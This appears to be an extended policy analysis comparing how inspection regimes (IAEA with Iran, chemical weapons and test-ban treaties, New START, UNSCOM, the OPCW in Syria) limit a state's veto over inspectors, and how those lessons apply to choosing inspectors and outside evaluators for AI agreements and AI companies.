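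There is better evidence that Iran used both kinds of restriction in the same way. It turned down four experienced inspectors after a Board resolution in November 2024, and a year later it ended the Cairo agreement on the day of another resolution. Both times, it responded to a political vote by restricting something the Agency needed for its technical work. Iran could have bargained this way in both cases without the first restriction leading to the second.

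The removals could still matter if the plants reopen. Inspectors would have to trace uranium through wrecked halls with no continuous record since June 2025, so those who knew the halls before the bombing would be especially useful. Iran could grant the access that governments have demanded and still use Article 9 to exclude those inspectors.

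## How other inspection treaties limit the veto

Since the IAEA wrote its rules on designation, governments have tried other ways of deciding who may inspect. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear testing let a state refuse an inspector but restrict when a refusal counts. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, restricted the reasons for refusing. The UN commissions that disarmed Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War gave it no veto. Iraq in 1997 and Syria from 2021 tested such rules.

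### A month's delay under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is verified by inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, who visit military sites and chemical factories. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, sends every member state the name, nationality, rank and qualifications of each candidate inspector. A state has 30 days to reject any of them in writing, and the rest count as designated.

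The 30 days start when the state acknowledges receipt of the list, which it must do immediately. In theory, a state could keep the period from starting by never acknowledging receipt. The IAEA's Additional Protocol prevents this by starting its period seven days after the Director General mails the notice.

A state can also object to an inspector it has already accepted and, like Iran, need not give a reason. But the objection takes effect only 30 days after the Secretariat receives it. The Secretariat names the inspectors when it announces an inspection, and from then on the state may not seek to remove any of them from that team.

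These two rules would have reduced the effect of Iran's letter of 16 September 2023. The inspectors it named could have worked until mid-October, carried out another monthly check at the enrichment plants and shown their successors around the halls. They would still have lost their assignments, because the rules delay a government's removal of inspectors by a month but don't prevent it.

The annex also has a firmer version of the IAEA's clause on repeated refusal. A state must accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them. If, "in the opinion of the Director-General", its refusals leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the Secretariat's work, he "shall refer the issue to the Executive Council", the OPCW's 41-state governing body. The clause does not require repeated refusals, and the Director-General alone makes the judgement, as the IAEA's Director General did under its 1961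 rules.

That wording would have put more pressure on the IAEA's leaders. Amano would have had to make a referral after complaining in 2010 that Iran's objections "hampered" inspections, and Grossi probably would have had to after his complaint in 2023. But a Director General could still avoid a confrontation by choosing milder words, and the annex does not commit the Executive Council to any particular action.

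The annex is much stricter on visas than Iran's agreement. A state must issue multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days, so it cannot lawfully accept an inspector and then stall the visa application.

### Nationality and the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and Iran, have not ratified it. Its text largely repeats the chemical weapons rules on silence, delay, announced inspections and referral (CTBTO, 2023). It is stricter about visas, which a state must issue within 48 hours of an application or as soon as the inspection team arrives.

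The treaty also restricts inspectors' nationality in advance. A member state that suspected a test could request an inspection, but no national of that state or of the inspected state could join the team of up to 40 people. The requesting state could propose an observer instead. The inspected government would therefore have one less reason to reject an inspector, since none would be a citizen of its accuser.

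Excluding nationals of the accusing state is a fairer way to address Iran's worry about inspectors from hostile states, because the same rule applies to everyone and no government can use it as a punishment. It would be hard to adopt for enrichment plants, though, because the IAEA inspects them routinely, without an accuser. If the agency instead excluded nationals of every state that had criticised Iran, it would lose inspectors from most of the few countries that train enrichment experts.

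Nobody has used these rules in a real dispute. Open Nuclear Network (2024), a research group, notes that inspectors had practised an on-site inspection and would do so again in 2025. But a country that hosts an exercise has invited the inspectors, so an exercise can't show whether a hostile government would admit them.

### Listed grounds in New START

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011 to February 2026. Each country sent its own inspectors to the other's bases after the host country had given notice that it accepted them.

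Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, a party that had agreed to an inspector could later object only if that person was under indictment for a crime on its territory, had a criminal conviction, had been expelled by that party or had broken the rules for inspections. The other side then had to recall the inspector promptly. The inspected party could object to aircrew members simply because it found them "unacceptable". The drafters evidently meant to protect inspectors more than aircrew. The text of START I, signed in 1991 and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, makes the same distinction.

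Iran said it removed the inspectors in 2023 because of the conduct of European governments, which would not have qualified as a reason under this list. A government could still abuse the list, since its own prosecutors bring indictments and its own officials decide whom to expel. But it would have to accuse a particular person of something, and others could ask for the evidence.

The parties also had a practical reason not to invent charges against inspectors. Each had inspectors on the other's list, so a false charge in Moscow could lead to one in Washington. The IAEA has no such leverage over Iran. Rejecting people by nationality would also have made no sense under these treaties, because every inspector came from the rival power and a ban on Americans or Russians would have ended inspections.

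Under New START, Russia had little power to reject individual American inspectors, but it could still shut all of them out. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt, complaining that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired.

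### The rules compared

The strictest rule applied to Iraq. In 1991 the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The monitoring plan that the Security Council approved that October required Iraq to "accept unconditionally the inspectors and all other personnel" whom the commission designated, according to a United Nations chronology. Iraq called the plan unlawful and at first refused to comply. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, was equally free to choose its teams.

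| | Who proposes inspectors | Does silence mean consent? | Grounds for removing an accepted inspector | When removal takes effect | Can it affect an announced inspection? | Who considers abuse | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards agreement with Iran | Director General | No | Any | At once | Yes | Board of Governors | In force |
| Additional Protocol | Director General | Yes, after three months | Any | At once | Yes | Board of Governors | In force in many states, but not Iran |
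| Chemical Weapons Convention | Technical Secretariat | Yes, after 30 days | Any | After 30 days | No | Executive Council | In operation |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Member states, and the Director-General for staff | Yes, after 30 days | Any | After 30 days | No | Executive Council | Not in force |
| New START | The other party | No, the party gives notice of agreement | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or breach of inspection rules | On notice, with prompt recall | Yes | The two parties, in a joint commission | Expired in February 2026 |
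| UNSCOM and UNMOVIC | The commission | Consent not needed | None | Never | No | Security Council | Closed in 1999 and 2007 |

Apart from the IAEA, the chemical weapons regime is therefore the only one of these still sending inspectors under its own rules. Its work in Syria was continuing as of September 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

### Iraq's expulsion of American inspectors

On 23 October 1997 the Security Council threatened a travel ban on Iraqi officials who obstructed UNSCOM. Five of the Council's 15 members abstained, including China, France and Russia. Six days later Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, wrote that no American could take part in UNSCOM's work in Iraq and gave those already there a week to leave. According to the IPS news report *IRAQ* (1997), he blamed the commission's slow progress. A UN embargo would stay in place until UNSCOM confirmed that Iraq had disarmed. Many observers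 thought Aziz also wanted to widen the split in the Security Council, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Collapse of Iraq-UNSCOM Relations* (1997).

Aziz said that Americans made up almost a third of UNSCOM's pool of about 180 people. UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, put the figure at 14%, well below the share from Chile, whose crews flew the helicopters. Six of the roughly 40 inspectors in Iraq at the time were reportedly American. Losing them took away a smaller share of inspectors than in 2023, when Iran removed a third of the core group.

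Butler nevertheless suspended all field operations on the day of the letter. According to the United Nations (1997) summary of his press briefing, he insisted that no country could decide which UN staff were acceptable and asked whether Britain would be next. From 3 November he tried to resume inspections with the Americans included, but Iraq blocked them day after day. Envoys from the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad but could not change Iraq's position. On 12 November the Security Council imposed the travel ban, this time unanimously.

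Iraq responded the next day by giving the Americans six and a half hours to leave by road. Butler then decided to withdraw nearly everyone, leaving nine people to look after the Baghdad office. Butler (1997) told the Security Council that he was doing so because Iraq had defied the Council's resolution. He told reporters that staying with "a non-American UNSCOM" would have meant completing Saddam Hussein's policy for him. China and Russia reportedly criticised the pullout.

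The gesture made it much harder to monitor Iraq, which had already been moving equipment and interfering with cameras. When a journalist asked what Iraq might be doing with its weapons, Butler said he did not know "because we can't see any more" (United Nations, 1997). The skeleton staff could still watch remote camera feeds, but he said it would be misleading to claim that this gave him any confidence.

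Meanwhile, the United States and Britain were sending more forces to the Gulf. Russia, which opposed an attack, negotiated with Baghdad, and the inspectors, including the Americans, returned on 21 November, a little over three weeks after Iraq's ban began.

Butler turned a partial exclusion into a complete one, so Iraq could not claim that inspections were continuing as normal. In 2023 Grossi instead kept the rest of his team at work. He had good reasons to, because Iran had a legal right to object, which Iraq did not, and withdrawing everyone would have left nobody checking Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. Butler's approach also depends on someone being able to make the state back down, and even Iraq did not back down for long. It ended cooperation on 31 October 1998, and UNSCOM left for good that December, just before American and British air strikes.

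### Spying under UNSCOM's cover

In 1997 Aziz had also accused UNSCOM of providing cover for American spying, particularly with the U-2 aircraft that photographed Iraq for UNSCOM. Butler rejected this outright. But in January 1999 US officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. That March the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's operation for three years to listen to the Iraqi military, without the commission's knowledge.

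The two reports show that Iraq's general suspicion was justified, and that the head of an inspectorate can sincerely give a false assurance about his staff. Neither shows that Butler was wrong about the aircraft, whose film he said belonged to UNSCOM. Iraq had no right to refuse any inspector, so it could not lawfully have excluded the people it suspected even if it had known who they were. Governments that want a veto over inspectors can cite this case.

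It is less clear how much a veto would have helped. To exclude just the spies, a state has to know who they are. Otherwise it has to ban a whole nationality, which removes honest inspectors and misses agents with other passports. Vetoing people also doesn't stop spying through devices hidden in equipment.

Changing how inspectors are employed does more to address the risk of spying. UNSCOM used about 1,000 people a year but had only about 160 full-time staff, and it borrowed many of its experts from governments. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, it required the new staff to be international civil servants, who, like IAEA inspectors, may not take instructions from any government. The UNSCOM affair is therefore a stronger argument that Iraq should have had a veto over inspectors than that Iran should keep its veto, although intelligence services can also recruit civil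 servants.

### Syria's refusal of a visa

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people. The OPCW doubted that Syria had declared its whole programme and in 2014 set up a Declaration Assessment Team to resolve the gaps. The team held its 24th round of talks in Damascus in February 2021.

The OPCW wanted the next round to begin on 18 May. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021) describes months of letters in which Syria objected to the lead technical expert and would not issue visas to every member of the team. In September the OPCW (2021) replied that refusing any of its experts would hamper the visit, and it did not offer a substitute.

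The OPCW suggested a short meeting in The Hague instead, and Syria agreed but asked the OPCW to pay for its delegation. The OPCW pointed out that Syria could avoid the expense by issuing the visas. It then proposed Beirut, but Syria insisted on excluding the expert from that meeting as well, according to the United Nations' summary of a 2022 debate, *Syria’s Declaration on Chemical Weapons Programme Remains Incomplete, Delegates Tell Security Council*. A meeting in Beirut would not have brought the expert onto Syrian territory, so Syria was evidently objecting to this person's part in the talks and not to a security risk at its sites.

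In May 2022 the OPCW and Syria settled for correspondence. That September the OPCW sent a list of the documents it needed, but Syria had supplied none of them by the time of the OPCW's August 2023 report.

The OPCW also sent a smaller team in January and April 2023 for what it called "limited in-country activities". In April the team took samples at two sites, and the samples contained signs of several chemical warfare agents that Syria had never declared. The OPCW gave Syria the results on 5 October, and on 9 October Syria agreed to receive the full team "without any conditions", according to the OPCW's November 2023 report. Atieh (2023) announced this in The Hague in *Statement of H.E Ambassador Milad Atieh*, but still accused the Secretariat of yielding to Western pressure. The talks ran from 30 October to 5 November, 32 months after the previous round.

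Syria has not explained why it refused the expert a visa or why it later gave way. The refusals began shortly after the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights on 21 April 2021, so Syria may have been retaliating. It gave way four days after receiving the sample results and several weeks before a meeting at which members urged states not to supply it with certain chemicals and equipment, so it may have hoped to look cooperative. Nothing suggests that it gave way because of a ruling about the expert.

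Unlike the IAEA with Iran, the OPCW kept its right to choose its own team. It never replaced the expert, and it treated the smaller visits as an addition to the talks, not a new format for them. It also kept collecting evidence, which Butler could not do after he pulled out of Iraq. But Syria gained almost three years in which 20 questions went unanswered, including where several hundred tonnes of chemical agents were, and the resumed talks did not settle them. At the end of 2023 the OPCW still considered Syria's declaration incomplete, a UN official told the Security Council (United Nations, *‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist in Syria’s Dossier on Dual-Use Chemical Agents*).

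Access improved much more after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities issued visas and opened sites to the OPCW, although 19 of 26 issues remained unresolved in June 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

The convention's rules on designation played almost no part in this dispute. Syria withheld a visa instead of lodging an objection, so the 30-day delay did not apply. Nor did the rule that protects an announced team, because it covers inspections and the expert was coming for talks. In its complaints, the OPCW relied on the general duty to cooperate with its staff and on a Security Council resolution rather than on the annex's deadline for visas.

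### Words and power

Formally, Syria had no right to turn away the expert, just as Iraq had no right to turn away Americans. The 2013 Security Council resolution that the OPCW cited required Syria to accept the personnel the OPCW designated and to give them unfettered access. Syria still held out for more than two years, much longer than Iraq, which backed down in about three weeks.

Even an unconditional duty to accept inspectors depended on powerful states being willing to enforce it, and Iraq and Syria faced very different pressure. By 12 November 1997 the Security Council was unanimous against Iraq, and American and British forces were gathering nearby. In 2022 the Council was divided over Syria. Russia, which could veto any new measure, argued that Syria was meeting its obligations and that Western states were using the OPCW to punish it.

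Some of the milder rules, such as treating silence as consent or delaying an objection's effect for 30 days, apply without a meeting or a vote. A state can still keep inspectors out, but it would then be openly breaking a treaty, whereas Iran could remove a third of the core group of inspectors and cite the article that allowed it. Referral to a governing body gives much weaker protection because it depends on how the members vote.

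It is unclear how well the automatic rules would hold up against a determined government. There is no well-known case of a state removing a group of OPCW inspectors as Iran removed the IAEA's. The rules may have discouraged states from trying, or chemical inspections may have given them less reason to try.

### Whether states would join without a veto

Defenders of the veto usually argue that governments would not join a treaty without one. The record partly supports this. Iraq accepted UNSCOM's terms because it had lost a war, not by choice. The treaties that states negotiated freely all kept some right to object to inspectors, even New START, whose parties had the most to gain from strict inspections. A treaty without any veto might protect its inspectors fully but attract few of the states that need inspecting.

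But states will accept a limited veto. More than 190, including Iran, have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which delays a veto and protects announced inspection teams from it. Tehran would therefore struggle to argue that such limits are incompatible with its sovereignty, because it has already accepted them for chemical weapons inspectors.

Iran could argue that nuclear plants are more sensitive than chemical plants, and that a state under threat of attack needs to be able to remove a suspected spy at once. A treaty could let the state suspend an inspector immediately if it made a specific accusation, but require 30 days for a removal without stated reasons. Neither the IAEA's agreements nor the chemical weapons rules make that distinction.

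When the IAEA's members negotiated the Additional Protocol, they could have adopted at least the limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose text was already several years old. They adopted its rule that silence counts as acceptance, but not the 30-day delay before an objection takes effect or the ban on removing inspectors from a team that has already been announced.

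## Choosing inspectors for agreements on AI

No treaty yet sends inspectors into AI data centres, so governments could still decide who chooses the inspectors before anyone relies on them. Researchers have published detailed plans for what the inspectors would do, but key passages leave open whether a government could turn an inspector away. Meanwhile, AI companies are setting a precedent by choosing which outside evaluators to let in.

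### What inspectors would do in a data centre

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips. These chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are scarce, expensive and countable. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors matching chip identifiers against a declared inventory, checking activity logs and examining the records of large training runs. Inspectors could also visit chip factories and sample chips midway through production to check for any monitoring features that states had agreed on. The host state would have to grant inspectors access for all of these checks.

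*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes joint monitoring of data centre entrances, and cameras inside to show whether anyone has added, removed or altered chips. It says inspectors would probably install their own cameras rather than rely on the operator's.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Its entry on inspection covers technology and labour but not who would choose the inspectors.

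Counting chips is routine work, like weighing cylinders at Natanz. Establishing what the chips have been computing takes more judgement. An inspector might have to read training code and decide whether an unfamiliar method is a harmless variant of an approved one or a new algorithm that the agreement forbids. Inspectors needed the same kind of judgement to assess the rearranged pipes at Fordow.

### What the proposals provide

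The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. A run above 10²² could start only after on-site inspectors representing the United States and China had both approved it in writing.

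Each of the two governments would presumably send its own inspectors, as under New START. But the draft's articles on governance, training and chips (III to V) do not specify how an inspector would be appointed or whether the host may refuse one.

The approval requirement would still protect inspectors to some extent. If China turned away every American inspector, a large training run in China could not lawfully begin. Iran faced no such consequence in 2023, because its centrifuges kept running regardless of who was on the inspection team. But a host could reject capable inspectors until the other side sent someone less capable, whose signature would count just as much. Chips that are already running also need no signature.

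Two other provisions are open to the kind of obstruction that Iran and Syria practised. Article V might require that inspectors be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours of an international airport, but it sets no deadline for visas. Under Article III, a council initially made up of the United States and China approves challenge inspections by consensus. Unless the separate article on challenge inspections overrides this, either country could block an inspection of its own sites without objecting to a particular inspector.

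Under the draft, inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site. This rule would prevent a dispute like the one over the pages IAEA inspectors carried from Fordow to Vienna.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider the human layers the most readily available, because a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve a list of open problems.

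Of the three human layers, interviews would be the most affected by a veto over inspectors. They work only if the interviewer can catch accomplices in a lie, so a state would gain by rejecting the best interviewers. The summary of the proposal does not cover who would select the interviewers or whether a state could refuse one. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies do not need the host to approve a named foreigner, so they are a useful backup where a host is likely to use its veto.

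Baker and colleagues also point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That rule would cover a state that refuses to let inspectors into a site, but not one that lawfully objects to a particular inspector, because such an objection looks like cooperation unless the agreement provides otherwise.

Other work looks more broadly at how to verify agreements on AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses several possible agreements and, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the Agency's methods to see which might suit AI. A realistic test of any such plan would assume that the host uses every right of refusal it has, starting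 with the best inspectors.

### Who chooses the evaluators now

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there.

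Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone further than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. It says its criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company, for example. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

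Six METR staff work inside Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. The first results showed that both are correct. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators gave their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

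The arrangement did allow open disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, which an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would probably have left out.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot involving several companies, also provides evidence of the opposite pressure. It acknowledges that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and that this affected the process. METR gave companies the option of leaving silently and set a high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes withheld unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might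 drop a weak claim anyway. Still, the report describes how dependence on access affects an evaluator's work more directly than anything public about IAEA inspectors in Iran.

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the group accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and computing credits. It has also assessed models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company involvement, because anyone could download them. A developer that keeps its best models private can refuse to give an evaluator access.

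Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it has strong social ties to AI companies (which it has disclosed), and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection is the most serious, because better conflict-of-interest rules could reduce the problem of social ties, but no rule that METR adopts can stop Anthropic from ending its access.

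In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), names embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. In September he had compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank cannot replace its supervisor with a more agreeable one, as a company could under a voluntary arrangement. A law would prevent this only if it took the choice of evaluator away from the company. Such a law may be hard to pass, since Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

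The European Union already has such a law. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The company has to provide the access, and the Commission sets the procedure for selecting the experts. The article does not appear to let a company reject an expert by name.

Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model directly when the information a company has supplied is insufficient, or when the EU's scientific panel issues an alert about systemic risk. Although this power is a fallback rather than a routine inspection, it is still the clearest existing example of an AI rule under which the inspected party does not choose the inspector.

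Government institutes that test models fall somewhere in between. The blogger tomsmilton writes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Anthropic could have withheld that access. The full terms of such agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company may object to a particular tester.

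### What carries over from Iran

Skilled people are scarce in both fields. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the research their treaty would restrict. An inspector would need much the same training to recognise that research, and most people with that training work for the companies under inspection or their competitors.

The inspector's judgement may matter even more for AI than for uranium, where written procedures cover the routine measurements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims an auditor could confirm. Replacing a strong evaluator with a weak one could therefore change the findings a great deal, and there would be no agreed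 measurement to check them against.

AI companies also have real secrets to protect. Someone who copied a leading model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would have the model itself, and an inspector could remember a good idea for training without copying anything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends limiting trial inspections to the largest data centres and designing them to protect trade secrets. It notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing their trade secrets.

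Evaluators can reduce the danger. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive details to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. But such rules depend on trust, and Chinese and American companies would have little reason to trust inspectors from the other's country. Suspicion of inspectors based on nationality would probably be stronger than in Iran, because the two leading AI powers would be inspecting each other.

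A company or state could also weaken scrutiny without breaking its commitments, as Iran did. For example, a company that promised to hire an external auditor could replace a sceptical auditor with a lenient one and still keep its promise, without missing a deadline or refusing access.

### What is different about AI

Iran's government both signed the safeguards agreement and controlled the plants. Under an AI treaty, the state would sign but a private company would often run the data centre, so either could keep an inspector out. Even after the government had accepted an inspector and issued a visa, the company could delay a building pass, a laptop or permission to read the code. A treaty would need deadlines for these as well as for visas.

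However, a company cannot claim sovereignty against its own government. The government can require it by law to admit inspectors and fine it if it refuses, whereas the IAEA cannot do either to Iran.

Companies may also worry about inspectors' ties to their competitors. A former OpenAI employee evaluating Anthropic might mean well and still pass useful knowledge to former colleagues, or hope to work with them again. Britain's institute recruits from American AI developers for what tomsmilton calls a "tour of duty" in government. This brings in people with current skills, but a company could reasonably ask where they will work next.

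Software also changes faster than a centrifuge hall. An inspector who knows how a company trained its models last year may not recognise this year's methods, so long familiarity with one site matters less than it did at Fordow, and rotating inspectors does less harm. Gaps in access are more serious, because a host that delayed a replacement by two months could hide an important stage of a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that testing only the finished model would miss them. Apollo is working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

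Finally, machines could one day do some of the checks without a person present. If chips kept trustworthy logs of their computations, inspectors would have less to judge.

### A pool of 30 inspectors

The wording of a veto over inspectors can matter a great deal. Suppose an agency has 30 inspectors for one country, including 10 specialists who can read training code and 20 people who do routine work. If the country may reject any 8 people without giving reasons, it can reject 8 of the specialists and leave only two. The agency has nobody to replace them with unless a rule requires it to keep specialists in reserve.

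If the country can reject any inspectors it chooses, it rejects 8 specialists and leaves 2. The agency loses 80% of its specialists, though only 27% of its inspectors overall. Rejecting 8 names at random would have removed between two and three specialists on average, and the chance that all 8 would be specialists is about 1 in 130,000. The pattern alone would therefore be strong evidence of targeting, unless the specialists had something else in common, such as nationality.

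If a cap limits the country to 2 refusals in total, at least 8 of the 10 specialists remain. But a cap of 2 refusals a year would let the country remove 8 specialists in 4 years, so the agency would have to train 2 new ones each year to maintain its numbers.

A rule that each replacement must be equally skilled works only if replacements exist. If the agency has r spare specialists, the number left after 8 refusals is

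2 + r, up to a maximum of 10

With four spares, a realistic number for a skill as scarce as enrichment expertise, six specialists remain. A stricter version of the rule would keep each rejected specialist at work until an equally skilled successor arrived, so all ten places would stay filled however few spares there were.

The effect on actual inspections depends on how the agency forms its teams. If it sends three people chosen at random and the country has had a free choice, the chance that none of them is a specialist is

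(20/22) × (19/21) × (18/20) ≈ 74%

so only about one team in four would include anyone able to read the code.

| Rule | Specialists left | Other inspectors | Random teams of three with a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 10 | 20 | 72% |
| 8 refusals, free choice | 2 | 20 | 26% |
| Cap of 2 refusals | 8 | 20 | 65% |
| 8 refusals, equal replacement, 4 spares | 6 | 20 | 56% |
| 8 refusals, equal replacement, 8 or more spares | 10 | 20 | 72% |

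An agency would assign a specialist to each important team rather than leave this to chance. With two specialists left, it could run only two such teams at a time, and the host would know in advance who was coming.

The example also assumes that the country knows who the specialists are. Iran does, because the IAEA has to send it each candidate's qualifications. An AI agreement could give the host each inspector's name, nationality and employment history for security checks, but not a skill rating. This would give limited protection, because the host could still infer a good deal about an inspector's skill from their employment history and from the first questions they ask.

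### Designs and their costs

The easiest improvement is to treat the host's silence as acceptance of the proposed inspectors. The host would then have to check the whole list by a deadline, and it might miss a spy whom a slower check would have caught. The rule should also cover visas and the company's own passes, or the delay will occur there instead.

A cap on refusals also restrains a host that is willing to object openly, and the example suggests it would keep most of the specialists. But a host with a real security problem might have to admit someone it distrusts after using up its quota. The agency, or a rival government supplying the inspectors, could exploit the cap by proposing several unacceptable people first. American courts let each side reject a few jurors without giving a reason and any number for a good reason, but forbid rejections based on race or sex. An AI agreement could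 similarly allow a few unexplained refusals and any number for a good reason, but bar refusals based on nationality alone.

It would then have to define good cause, which is harder for AI than it was for New START. A criminal conviction or a breach of inspection rules is easy to list. Recent work for a competitor is also a fair ground for objection, but if 7 of the 10 specialists in the example had worked for one, a host could lawfully remove all 7, nearly as many as under free choice. Requiring inspectors to wait a year or two after leaving a competitor would be a reasonable compromise. A longer wait would protect secrets better but leave the agency with inspectors whose knowledge was out of date. Requiring reasons could also force a state that suspects an inspector of spying to reveal how it came to suspect them.

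Under random assignment, neither the host nor the agency's managers can choose who goes to a particular site, so an evaluator gains little by being known as lenient. But it requires a large pool, and the table shows that drawing at random from a mixed pool can leave a team with no one who can read the code. The agency should draw separately from the specialists and the others, so that every important team has at least one specialist. If only a few specialists remain, randomising their assignments will have little effect.

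Paying inspectors centrally removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and a levy on AI companies could fund it. The draft treaty would instead charge the members of its governing council, initially just the United States and China, and either could weaken inspections by paying late. Central payment would change little for evaluators like METR, which already take no fee but depend on companies for access. It is worth having only if inspectors also have a right of entry that the company cannot cancel.

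Overlapping terms would preserve knowledge when people leave. If each of the 10 specialists served for five years and the agency staggered their terms, two would leave every year. If the host could also refuse two inspectors a year and did so, the agency could lose four. If a replacement takes 18 months to train, as at the IAEA, the agency would need about six people in training at any time. Training that many is expensive when AI companies are competing for the same people. An overlap also keeps a rejected inspector on site for some weeks, which a host will resist if it suspects spying. The agreement could let the host suspend that person's access to the most sensitive material during the handover.

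Technical monitoring could reduce the number of visits, and so the number of inspectors a host can object to. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies, which would remove the best reason for refusing inspectors. But the tools are not ready, and the host would keep some influence over them. The network taps that Baker and colleagues describe are "mutually vetted" devices, so a government could reject a design, ask for another review or delay the installation. People would still have to check the devices for tampering and interpret odd readings. Even so, the two sides would vet a design once rather than every inspector, and removing an approved device would attract more attention than removing a good inspector.

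Unlike these measures, the draft treaty's approval rule puts a host that refuses inspectors at a disadvantage, because a large training run cannot start until both inspectors have signed. An agreement could strengthen the rule by requiring at least one signature from a qualified specialist, so that a host that rejected all the specialists could not start a large run. A rival government could then block legitimate training by failing to send anyone, but a deadline would limit this. If no qualified inspector arrived within, say, two weeks of a request, the run could go ahead under recorded monitoring. The rule would work only for activities that need permission to start. For chips already in use, the agreement would still need a cap on refusals and a requirement that rejected specialists stay until their successors arrive.
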